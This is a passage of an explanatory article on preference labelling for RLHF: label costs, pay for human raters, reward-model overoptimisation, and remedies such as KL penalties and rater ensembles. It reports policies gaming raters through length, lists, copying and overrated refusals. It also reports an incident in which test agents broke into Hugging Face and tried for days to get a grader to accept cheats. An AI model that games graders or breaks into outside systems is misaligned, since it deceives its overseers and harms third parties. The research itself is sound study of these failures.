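These changes are hypothetical. The ratios use unrounded costs, which is why the unchanged estimate gives 12 and not 11. If all the changes happened at once, with cheaper tokens, longer reasoning and more expensive experts, the human label would cost about 200 times as much as the AI one.

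Even at a high ratio, AI labels still cost money. *Limited Preference Data?* (2025) describes human preference data as slow and laborious to collect, but also calls AI pipelines computationally intensive, because they often need powerful models to write the answers and label them. The researchers instead create synthetic preference pairs inside the language model's embedding space, the numerical form in which it represents text, so they don't have to write and label new answers.

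### Which human labels developers still buy

According to Lambert, nobody outside the large laboratories knows how much of their preference data comes from people. He reports that professional workforces still produce datasets for the most popular models. Apart from preferences, developers now pay people mainly to write prompts and handle tasks at the limit of what models can do.

New public datasets also include harder material. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset of over 40,000 human-annotated samples that includes tasks in science, coding and languages other than English. Reward models trained on it scored 82.4 per cent on RM-Bench and 73.7 per cent on JudgeBench, about ten points above the best existing reward models that the NVIDIA team knew of. Human labels could evidently still improve a rater in 2025, although the team was reporting on its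 own data.

*ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref, a collection of 10,461 answer pairs, each judged by two experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers. Four judgements per pair cost at least four times as much as one, and more if the experts charge a higher rate. After the researchers filtered the pairs by length, about 26 per cent of the judgements were ties, which they left out of both training and testing. A developer who did the same would pay for many judgements that were never used to train the reward model.

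*ResponseRank* is an attempt to get more from the remaining labels by learning how strong each preference is. The MultiPref annotators said whether their preference was clear or slight, and the dataset also records how long they took. Collecting this information adds little to the cost of a label when the annotator is already reading both answers.

People also remain useful for checking the finished policy. Lee and colleagues had three people judge each of about 2,000 sets of answers. Dubois and colleagues paid $242 to have people evaluate one model on 805 instructions. Such checks cost little compared with paying people to score every answer in training, so a team that saves a lot of money by automating the training scores has little reason to economise on the final check.

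Another way to save is to send people only the pairs where their judgement is likely to be most useful. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) describes studies that do this through active learning, in which the current model helps choose the next examples for people to label. A simple version would send people the pairs on which the rater is least certain.

Suppose a model labels all 92,000 Reddit pairs for $5,500, and people then judge the 20% it was least confident about for another $12,300. The total is about $18,000, compared with $62,000 if people labelled every pair. However, the model can be confident and wrong, and people would never see those pairs. A developer could also have people judge a small random sample to find out how often that happens.

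*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) combines human and AI annotation on a larger scale. Its early phases reuse existing preference data, including Preference 700K, a collection drawn from eight sources. Reusing old labels is cheaper than buying new ones from humans or AI, but the old labels are for answers from other models.

### The people who rate Google's answers

The price of a label differs from the wage of the person who produces it. Thousands of contract workers reviewed answers from Google's chatbot, then called Bard, for as little as $14 an hour, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*. That is two thirds of the median hourly rate that Dubois and colleagues paid on Amazon's crowdworking site. The Bard workers were at the Google contractors Appen and Accenture, and complained of having to work very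 fast.

Human rating for Google was still a sizeable business in 2025. That February, Fortune (2025) reported that the Alphabet Workers Union had filed a complaint with the US National Labor Relations Board against GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary. The union said GlobalLogic managed about 1,800 employees who did rating, labelling and training for Google's AI products. It accused the firm of illegally restricting discussion of pay and of dismissing a worker who had started such discussions.

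In April, GlobalLogic employees published a letter demanding fairer pay and more job security. The total number of people who do rating work for Google isn't public. A person who had been working with the GlobalLogic raters told The Nation (2025) that it could be as many as 12,000, across seven to ten contractors. Some of the GlobalLogic raters supported engineers working on Gemini. GlobalLogic declined to comment.

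Raters may bear some of the cost of human rating. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, lists unpaid training time and waiting for work among their grievances. Lee and colleagues left annotator training out of their $0.67 estimate to keep it simple, but where workers train without pay, the developer's bill doesn't include training either.

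## When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

With automated rating, people no longer judge each new answer, which saves money but means nobody notices straight away when the rater gets one wrong. Early in training this does little harm, since the score and the quality of the answers rise together. If training goes on long enough, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimisation.

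### How training finds the rater's mistakes

The problem develops in four steps:

1. The rater learns from pairs of answers that earlier models wrote, so it is most accurate on answers of that kind.
2. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, which begins to write answers unlike any in those pairs. Researchers call this distribution shift.
3. The rater scores the new answers anyway. Some scores are too high and others too low, and there are no human labels to correct them.
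4. An answer whose score is too high gets a positive advantage, so the policy becomes more likely to write others like it. Answers whose scores are too low become rarer.

A rater can be right on average and still mislead the policy badly. Its errors don't cancel out, because training makes overrated answers more common and drops underrated ones.

Picking the best of many answers has the same effect, and there it is easier to see. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? A small rater chose among a language model's answers, and a much larger rater then scored the choice:

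| Answers to choose from | The small rater's choice | Small rater's score | Large rater's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado, with winds full of sharp debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole, which lets water in and damages passing vehicles | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The small rater picked the right answer from ten, but from 100 it picked the tornado, which it scored far above the sponge. The large rater's high score for the pothole shows that results on a single question are erratic, and the pattern becomes clear only in averages over many questions.

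Some loss is unavoidable even on familiar answers. Suppose a score is true quality plus random noise, and both follow bell curves of equal width. A high score then reflects both quality and luck, and each extra point of score brings only half a point of quality on average. Average quality still rises with the score, so this kind of noise can't explain a decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to unfamiliar answers, where patterns from the rater's training data no longer hold. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the preference pairs, the rater may keep rewarding length after it stops improving answers.

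### Measuring the decline

Researchers would need an enormous number of human judgements to track true quality through many training runs. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead replaced the human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They called it the gold model and treated its score as the true quality.

The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models, the proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n selection or PPO, and tracked the gold and proxy scores as the policy moved away from its starting point.

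The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with two formulas, in which d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one:

- Best-of-n: R = d · (α − β · d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. Roughly, α sets how quickly the policy improves with distance, and β sets how quickly the rater's errors reduce that improvement. This β is unrelated to the KL weight in the training objective.

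The team found both formulas by trying different shapes, without a theory that predicted them. They chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 answers (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails at the very start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

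### Where the gold score peaks

The gold score is highest where its slope is zero. For reinforcement learning, the slope is

dR/dd = α − β · log d − β

Setting this to zero gives log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1)

Take α = 1 and β = 0.3, values chosen only for illustration. The exponent is 2.33, so d is about 10.3 and the KL divergence, d², is about 106 nats. The gold score at the peak works out as β · d, or 3.1. The rest of the curve looks like this:

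| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.58 |
| 25 | 5.0 | 2.59 |
| 106 | 10.3 | 3.09 |
| 400 | 20.0 | 2.03 |
| 786 | 28.0 | 0 |

In this example, stopping too early is much safer than stopping too late. At 25 nats the policy already has 84 per cent of the largest possible gain, and at 786 nats it is no better than when it started. In an ordinary training run, though, the developer sees only the proxy score, which does not show when the true gain has passed its peak.

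### What moves the peak

With a larger rater, training can go further before the gold score starts to fall. In reinforcement learning, the same α fitted raters of every size, while β fell smoothly as the rater grew. The location of the peak depends exponentially on α/β, so a small drop in β moves it a long way. In the example, lowering β from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from 106 to about 403 nats and raises the best gold score from 3.1 to 5.0.

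More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, raters of all sizes did little better than chance. With more, they all improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference to the gold score, whereas training once on 8,000 different comparisons raised it substantially.

Policy size seemed to have little effect on overoptimization. Gao and colleagues compared their usual policy with a larger one of 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started out better and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at about the same KL divergence, with about the same gap between proxy and gold scores. They tested only these two sizes, which isn't enough to rule out a trend.

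KL divergence is a poor way to compare how strongly two methods have optimised against a rater. Reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to overoptimise it. A policy can also increase its divergence by changing in ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

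### A model in the place of people

The main weakness of the experiment is the gold model. Reward models tend to make similar mistakes, so the proxy and gold models may both give high scores to answers that people would reject. The gold model's labels were also perfectly consistent, unlike human labels.

Human labels can differ from what people want, and the experiment leaves this out. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball without grasping it. A rater that predicted those labels perfectly would still have rewarded this behavior.

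They also warn against extrapolating to more capable models. None of their models could deliberately manipulate a rater, and they expect the formulas may not hold for models that can. Most of their results come from one set of instructions, though they saw similar curves in a second setting, a question-answering system that searches the web.

### The same curve without a separate rater

Methods such as DPO train a policy directly on preference pairs, so they have no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether DPO and two related methods avoid the problem. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, allowed each to move different distances from its starting point, and had GPT-4 compare their summaries with those in the dataset.

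Win rates again rose and then fell as the policies moved further from their starting point. When Rafailov and colleagues let the policies move a long way, the policies performed best after training on only a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model got worse almost immediately. This doesn't necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues' finding on policy size, because in these methods the policy also acts as the rater, so a smaller policy also means a smaller rater.

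Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d, which they had used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The evidence for a peak is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular formula. In 2026, Liu and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall when they trained policies against judges that graded without reasoning.

### How much training the labels can support

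Gao and colleagues found no equally clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, the gain in true quality can be at most

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ measures how much answers vary in quality, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

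The formula contains two limits, and the lower one applies. The first comes from the KL divergence, because a policy that stays close to its starting point can favour the best answers only slightly. The second comes from the data. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and provide no information about any others, so the policy can at best choose the best answer among those compared. The quality of that answer rises very slowly as the number of answers grows.

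Suppose M is 92,000, as in the Reddit collection, and one possible answer in a thousand is relevant to any given prompt. The data limit is then 5.2 nats, and a larger KL divergence can't raise the maximum gain. Ten times as many labels would raise the limit to 7.5 nats but the maximum gain by only 20 per cent. Developers should therefore let the KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They can't apply these numbers directly to a training run, though, because reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than selection does for the same improvement.

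Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They measured the highest gold score each proxy could reach with best-of-n, and with an idealised version of KL-penalised training that reweights answers from the starting model. The square root of log M accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in that peak when the labels were noise-free, and about 95 to 96 per cent when they were noisy. Plain log M fitted nearly as well, and slightly better in two of the noisy tests, so the experiments are good evidence that extra labels bring diminishing returns, but not enough to determine the exact formula.

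They also used neither human raters nor a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The theory only sets an upper limit on the gain. For quality to fall, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the rater also has to score answers inaccurately when it has little information about them.

### When a KL penalty fails

The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, but Gao and colleagues found that it helped surprisingly little. With the penalty, their policies reached a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but the gold score was no better. The penalty only kept the policy closer to its starting point, much as stopping training early would have. They caution that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

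*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that, with an ordinary reward model, PPO with a KL penalty produced a much better policy than PPO without one. This seems to conflict with the result from Gao and colleagues, but they compared policies at equal distances from the starting point, whereas this experiment compared finished policies, and the unpenalised one had moved much further. Both results are consistent with a penalty that helps mainly by keeping the policy from passing the peak. The researchers also trained a pessimistic reward model, designed to avoid overestimates, and concluded that it made the penalty unnecessary.

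A more basic weakness is that KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small even when a policy drastically changes a small share of its answers. Suppose the SFT model writes a certain nonsensical answer once in a million attempts, and the rater mistakenly gives it a score of 10,000. A policy that writes it once in a thousand attempts raises its average score by about 10 points. The KL divergence is only about 0.006 nats, and the other 999 answers in 1,000 are no better than before.

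Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the rater's scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of very high scores falls more slowly than exponentially, some policies can reach any average score with almost zero KL divergence from the starting model. When errors cause the extreme scores, those policies can be no more useful than the starting model. If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, the KL penalty works, and weakening it allows quality to keep rising.

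Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of texts with two open reward models, which had 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, which appears to be the safe case, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model would overrate, but what they found was so improbable that using it in 1 per cent of answers would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03 points.

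That is only partly reassuring, because Kwa and colleagues think a rater's errors are probably not independent of answer quality. A bounded score, such as the 1-to-10 scale in direct RLAIF, rules out the extreme case, but a policy can still exploit a rater that wrongly gives tens.

Other measures of distance penalise rare, drastic changes more heavily than KL divergence does. The chi-squared divergence squares each change in probability and divides the result by the original probability. In the example of the nonsensical answer, it is about 1, while the KL divergence is 0.006. According to *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), Huang and colleagues have shown that a chi-squared penalty gives guarantees that a KL penalty can't. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves a related result for Rényi divergence, which limits how far extreme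 scores can inflate the average.

A shortcut can also incur only a small KL penalty because it is already common. If one in twenty of the SFT model's answers uses a trick that the rater overrates, a policy that always uses the trick has moved only about 3 nats from the SFT model in KL divergence. *ARMOR* (2026) describes this kind of collapse in policies that had already been through reinforcement learning and were being trained further. A much stronger penalty didn't solve the problem, because it discouraged good changes along with bad ones.

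*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) looked for a penalty weight that would favour real improvement over both reward hacking and no change. In two of four small grid games, no KL penalty weight did this in any run. The games were simple, but the results show that a suitable weight may not exist.

The penalty weight also determines how much training magnifies a scoring error. With Lee and colleagues' setting of 0.05, overrating an answer by 0.1 points makes the ideal policy about seven times as likely to write it as an equally good answer scored correctly. In *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) analyse this effect in a simple neural network. They show that a small average error on the starting model's answers doesn't guarantee a good policy, because errors on high-scoring answers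 matter much more.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage without repairing the rater. It also cites large training runs from 2025 that succeeded with no KL penalty. But at least one of those runs used rule-based rewards, so its success is weak evidence that a learned rater is safe without the penalty.

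### Asking people again

A KL penalty keeps the policy near answers that the rater can judge. Developers can instead collect human labels for the policy's new answers and retrain the rater on them.

In the best-known early test, Ziegler and colleagues report two different figures for the preference for fresh labels on Reddit summaries, 71 per cent in their introduction and 64 per cent in their table of results. The table also gives 65 per cent for news articles. The table's figures are safer because the method behind them is given with the table. Three people judged each of 1,024 texts, and the majority decided.

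Even these may be partly due to chance, because results varied a good deal between runs. In the same table, a policy trained on 60,000 labels beat one trained on 30,000 only 40 per cent of the time on Reddit summaries.

Gao and colleagues' formula gives a rough idea of how much refreshing the rater could help. They assume that a developer divides a run into k equal stages, retrains the rater before each one, and gets the same α and β every time. If the distances d simply add up, the final gold score rises by

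β · d · log k

In the example with β = 0.3 and d = 10.3, four stages would add 4.3 to the gold score, raising it from 3.1 to 7.4. They didn't test this prediction, and they expect it to fail when the stages become very short. Refreshing the rater also doesn't remove the loss from random noise, which is present even on familiar answers.

Ziegler and colleagues collected labels faster early in the run, so three quarters of the labels due during training had arrived by the halfway point. Training paused whenever the labels fell behind schedule. A bug in the labelling, the reward model's training or the policy's training could break the whole run. Quality control also suffered, because by the time the labelling firm identified a careless labeller, the reward model might already have trained on some of that person's labels.

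They concluded that working in batches would be better. The developer collects labels, trains the rater, freezes it while the policy trains, and then collects labels on the new policy's answers. This gives the labelling firm time to check its work and lets engineers fix one stage without running the others. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic updated their raters and policies with fresh human feedback roughly once a week.

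New labels can't correct a mistake that raters keep making. Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting labels, but their policy still copied whole sentences, which raters rewarded. The team says ongoing labelling made the problem harder to catch because it complicated quality control.

A prompted rater does not need the retraining because it was never trained on a particular policy's answers. But like a frozen reward model, it stays fixed during a run, so the policy can learn to produce answers that the rater overrates, such as the refusals that earned high grades in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

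Capable models now also look for weaknesses in scorers outside training. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and a summary by its co-author Greenblatt (2026), the agents took less than four hours to find a way to cheat throughout the test, then spent days trying to get its scorer to accept the cheats. The scorer graded an evaluation and didn't supply a training reward, so this wasn't strictly reward hacking, but it shows how much effort such models can put into fooling a grader.

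## Why equally accurate raters fail differently, and what combining them achieves

Larger raters with more preference data can guide a policy further before its answers get worse. But raters of the same size, with the same training data and nearly the same accuracy, can make different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much such raters diverge during training, and tested whether several raters together are harder to exploit than one.

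### Twenty-five raters that look the same

They began by pretraining five copies of Google's T5 model from scratch at each of three sizes: base (220 million parameters), large (770 million) and XL (3 billion). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. The five copies at each size had different random seeds. A random seed is a number that determines all the random choices in pretraining, such as the starting value of each parameter and which texts the model reads.

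They then fine-tuned each copy five times on each task, changing only the seed, which gave 25 raters for each size and task. Two tasks used preference pairs for Reddit summaries and helpful dialogue. The third task was summarizing XSum news articles, and its raters were entailment models like the one Roit and colleagues used, which check only whether the article supports the summary.

| Raters | Reddit summaries | Helpful dialogue | News summaries |
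|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 65.8 ± 0.3% | 66.7 ± 0.7% | 86.7 ± 0.9% |
| Large | 69.3 ± 0.7% | 68.5 ± 0.4% | 88.3 ± 1.2% |
| XL | 71.4 ± 0.8% | 69.2 ± 0.6% | 91.3 ± 0.5% |

The table gives the average accuracy on held-out examples and the standard deviation across the 25 raters. Most of the XL summary raters were within about one percentage point of 71.4 per cent, so a developer had little reason to choose one over another based on accuracy.

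The raters' differences showed when they had to pick the best of many answers. The SFT model wrote 64 summaries of each Reddit post, and each rater chose one. Two XL raters with different pretraining seeds chose the same summary only 26 per cent of the time. Raters that shared a pretraining seed and differed only in fine-tuning agreed 43 per cent of the time. Random picks would match 1.6 per cent of the time.

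Some of this disagreement is harmless, since several of the 64 summaries may be equally good. A stricter test is to have other raters score the chosen summaries. When an XL rater chose from 64 summaries instead of taking the first one, the average score rose by 2.21 points on its own scores. The gain was 1.96 points when raters with the same pretraining seed scored the same choices, and 1.68 points, about a quarter less than the original 2.21, when raters with a different pretraining seed did.

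Every 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the team sampled five summaries of each post from the policy and compared how pairs of raters ranked them. The rankings became less alike as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty and between raters with different pretraining seeds.

Eisenstein and colleagues call the cause underspecification, meaning that the preference pairs don't determine how a rater should score unfamiliar answers. Suppose summaries that cover the main point also tend to be slightly longer. One rater may rely mostly on content and another mostly on length, and both will predict people's choices about equally well. Their scores diverge only when the policy writes a long summary that misses the point.

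### Giving the raters a common zero

If raters make different mistakes, combining their scores should cancel some of those mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five raters. The raters in a pretraining ensemble each have a different pretraining seed, while those in a fine-tuning ensemble all come from the same pretrained model. The policy's reward is the mean of the five scores, their median, or the mean minus the standard deviation, which lowers the reward when the raters disagree.

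The raters need a common zero point before their scores are combined, because adding a constant to all of a rater's scores on a prompt doesn't change its Bradley-Terry loss. Suppose five raters add 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 to their scores on the beach post, and otherwise differ by only a point or two. The median is then always the third rater's score, so the other four have no influence. The standard deviation mostly measures the spread of the constants. The constants don't affect how the mean ranks the summaries, since they raise every summary's mean score by the same 20 points.

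To fix this, the team added a squared term to the loss for each preference pair:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) + η · ( r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l) )²

They set η to 0.01. The new term is then about 406 if a rater scores the two beach summaries 101.2 and 100.4, and zero if it scores them 0.4 and −0.4. The gap is 0.8 in both cases, so the first term is the same, and training moves the scores towards the pair centred on zero. The new term doesn't shrink the gap, because it is zero for any two scores that are equal and opposite. The entailment raters didn't need this term, since they learn from labels on single summaries and have no free constant.

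### One mistaken rater, or five

The following scores are invented. Summary A of the beach post is good. Summary B is about a different festival, and only the fourth rater overrates it. Summary C copies long passages from the post, and all five raters overrate it.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 | Mean | Median | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
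| A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| C | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

A policy trained against the fourth rater alone would learn to write summaries like B. All three ways of combining the scores rank A above B, though the mean does so only narrowly. If the fourth rater had given B a score of 5.0, B's mean would have risen to 1.0, above A's, while its median would have stayed at 0.1.

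None of the three helps against C. The raters agree closely on C, so subtracting the standard deviation lowers its score by only 0.1, and even its lowest score is higher than any score for A.

Statistics gives the general rule. If each rater's error has variance s², and the errors of any two raters have correlation c, the variance of the average error of M raters is

s² · ( c + (1 − c) / M )

Averaging five raters cuts the error variance to a fifth if their errors are independent, but only to 0.6 of the original if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, no number of raters can bring it below half. This is why varying the pretraining seed across raters can help more than adding raters that share a seed. The formula also covers only errors that are as likely to be too high as too low. If every rater overrates copied text by one point, the average will also be one point too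 high.

### How much the ensembles helped

Eisenstein and colleagues used T5-large as the policy for both summary tasks and PaLM 2 XXS for dialogue. Two automated judges assessed the results, with no human evaluation. One was T5-XXL, a larger T5 trained on the same task data as the raters (79.5 per cent accurate on Reddit summaries). The other was PaLM 2 L, prompted to compare each answer with the SFT model's. The team collected eight verdicts with the two answers in each order and took the majority.

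In best-of-n selection with the mean score, T5-XXL preferred the chosen answer to an ordinary SFT answer this often:

| Task and rater size | Single rater | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries (best of 64), base | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Reddit summaries (best of 64), large | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Reddit summaries (best of 64), XL | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
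| Helpful dialogue (best of 32), base | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Helpful dialogue (best of 32), large | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Helpful dialogue (best of 32), XL | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Pretraining ensembles did best in every row of the table. The choice between mean, median and more conservative methods of combining scores mattered much less. For XL raters on summaries, the four methods tested, including taking the lowest score, all gave results between 88.3 and 90.0 per cent.

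Ensembles are expensive, and the same money might train a larger rater. Five base raters have 1.1 billion parameters in total, more than one large rater, yet their win rate on summaries was 72.1 per cent, against 79.2 per cent for the large rater. Five large raters, which together are bigger than one XL rater, did about as well as it on summaries (85.0 against 85.3) and slightly better on dialogue (79.2 against 77.9). An ensemble therefore makes most sense once a developer has the largest rater that is practical to train. A pretraining ensemble also requires repeating pretraining, the most expensive stage of training, which few developers could afford for a large model.

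In reinforcement learning the benefit was larger, because the policies moved much further from the SFT model. These are T5-XXL's average scores for dialogue policies trained against base raters, again using the mean:

| KL weight | Single rater | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

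With a strong penalty, the choice of rater hardly mattered. As the team weakened the penalty, policies trained against single raters got much worse. Policies trained against pretraining ensembles first improved and then fell to 1.22, somewhat below their score under the strong penalty. The ensembles delayed overoptimisation and made it milder, but didn't prevent it.

The PaLM 2 judge, which assessed only the policies trained with XL raters, also preferred ensembles to single raters. But it found more reward hacking than T5-XXL did, with win rates that fell as the policies moved further from the SFT model. T5-XXL had learned from the same preference pairs as the raters, so it probably gave high scores to some of the same bad answers. A bigger judge trained on the same data as the raters is therefore a poor check for reward hacking.

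### Habits that every rater rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for changes in the answers themselves, and found five that the ensembles failed to stop.

On helpful dialogue, the policy began to write lists. Lists made up about 8 per cent of both preferred and rejected answers in the preference data, so those overall percentages don't suggest that people like lists. The raters still rewarded them, and after training about 50 per cent of the policy's answers were lists, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members.

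After training, summaries of Reddit posts were twice as long and copied more from the posts. The longest overlap between summary and post also doubled, although longer summaries would overlap more anyway. People had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and training greatly amplified both tendencies.

News summaries did the opposite, becoming shorter and containing fewer numbers. A short, vague summary makes few claims, so an entailment model has little to mark as unsupported. Ensembles helped only slightly on this task, and pretraining ensembles were hardly better than fine-tuning ones. The team suspects that every rater led the policy to the same simple strategy.

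Agreement among raters is a reasonably good sign that a score is reliable when the answers resemble those in the training data, where raters tend to disagree on the hard cases. It is not a dependable sign for unfamiliar answers, because raters that learned the same trend, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, may all extend it in the same way. They then agree because they have the same training data and similar networks.

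Eisenstein and colleagues suspect the same weakness in other methods that estimate a single network's uncertainty without measuring how far an answer is from the preference data. They recommend work on methods that do measure this distance, but didn't test any. They are less optimistic about ensembles than Coste and colleagues, whose earlier study found them effective against overoptimisation. The earlier study used synthetic preference labels, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues used human ones.

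### Averaging the raters' parameters

An ensemble of five raters has to score every answer five times. In *WARM*, a Google DeepMind study, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) avoid this by averaging the raters' parameters instead of their scores. They fine-tune several copies of one pretrained model on the same preference pairs, starting from different points in supervised fine-tuning and varying the data order, learning rate and other settings. They then average each parameter across the copies to get a single rater that takes no more compute to run than any one of them.

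Averaging the parameters of two neural networks usually produces a network that doesn't work, because the two may store the same skill in different parameters. It works here because the copies share their pretraining and their parameters are still similar. Averaging takes little compute, but it can't be used on ensembles of separately pretrained raters, which worked best for Eisenstein and colleagues, so it gives up the most useful source of variety.

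Ramé and colleagues argue that averaging parameters has a different advantage, because it favours patterns that most of the copies learned. In their simplified model, averaging scores gives a pattern learned by a share p of the copies a weight proportional to p, while averaging parameters gives it a weight proportional to p². Suppose nine copies in ten learn that a summary should mention the main point, and one in ten learns a quirk from a few wrong labels. Averaging scores then weights the main point 9 times as heavily as the quirk, while averaging parameters weights it 81 times as heavily.

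A test with two raters gave results consistent with this. The researchers reversed a quarter of the training labels. The rater with averaged parameters reproduced fewer of the reversed labels than an ordinary ensemble did, and was more accurate on summaries from new policies.

The reinforcement learning experiments followed the recipe of Lee and colleagues, using PaLM XXS raters to train a PaLM XS policy to summarize Reddit posts. The policy trained against an average of six raters won 79.4 per cent of comparisons with a policy trained against the best single rater. Averaging ten raters instead of six delayed the decline in quality but didn't raise the peak, perhaps because the four added raters were less accurate.

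The 79.4 per cent is less impressive than it looks because PaLM L both labelled the preference pairs and judged the policies. The figure therefore measures how well the policy matched the preferences of the model that its raters had learned to imitate. The comparison with ordinary ensembles is also incomplete, because those had only two members to save compute, although averaging two raters did beat an ensemble of that size.

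The method can't remove an error that all the copies share, and the p² argument suggests it would keep such an error at full strength. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every rater relies mainly on length, the averaged rater probably will too.

### Merging experts inside one rater

In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) create the variety inside a single rater. They start with an SFT model and replace each feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, with eight copies called experts. One expert is always active and supplies three quarters of the block's output. For each token, a small router selects two, four or six of the other seven to supply the rest. After training the model on preference pairs, they merge the eight experts into one block by a weighted average, using 1,000 of the pairs to tune how much each of the seven counts in that average.

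With the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, the merged rater took about two hours to train, compared with one hour for an ordinary rater and four for an ensemble of four. It scored answers as fast as the ordinary rater, while the ensemble took four times as long. With GPT-4.1 nano as the judge, the policy trained against the six-expert merged rater won 36.4 per cent of comparisons with the ordinary rater's policy and lost 21.3 per cent, with the rest tied. It won 22.0 per cent of comparisons with a policy trained on the ensemble's mean score and lost 17.6 per cent.

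All the raters in this experiment were weak. On Anthropic's helpful dialogue, the ordinary TinyLlama rater picked the preferred answer 44.6 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing, and the best merged rater reached 57.6 per cent. With the merged rater, quality as scored by the gold model still declined after its peak, though less than with the ordinary rater. The gold model, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, was trained on the same preference data, so like T5-XXL it may have missed some of the hacking. The experts all start as copies of one block, so they probably share many errors.

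### Making very high scores worth less

Developers can also leave the rater as it is and change how its score becomes a reward. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, propose

u = log σ( r − r_ref )

Here r is the score of the policy's answer, and r_ref is the score of a good enough answer to the same prompt. Well below the reference, the new reward u rises almost as fast as the score. Raising the score from three points below the reference to two points below adds 0.92 to u. Above the reference, u flattens out, and raising the score from two points above to three adds only 0.08.

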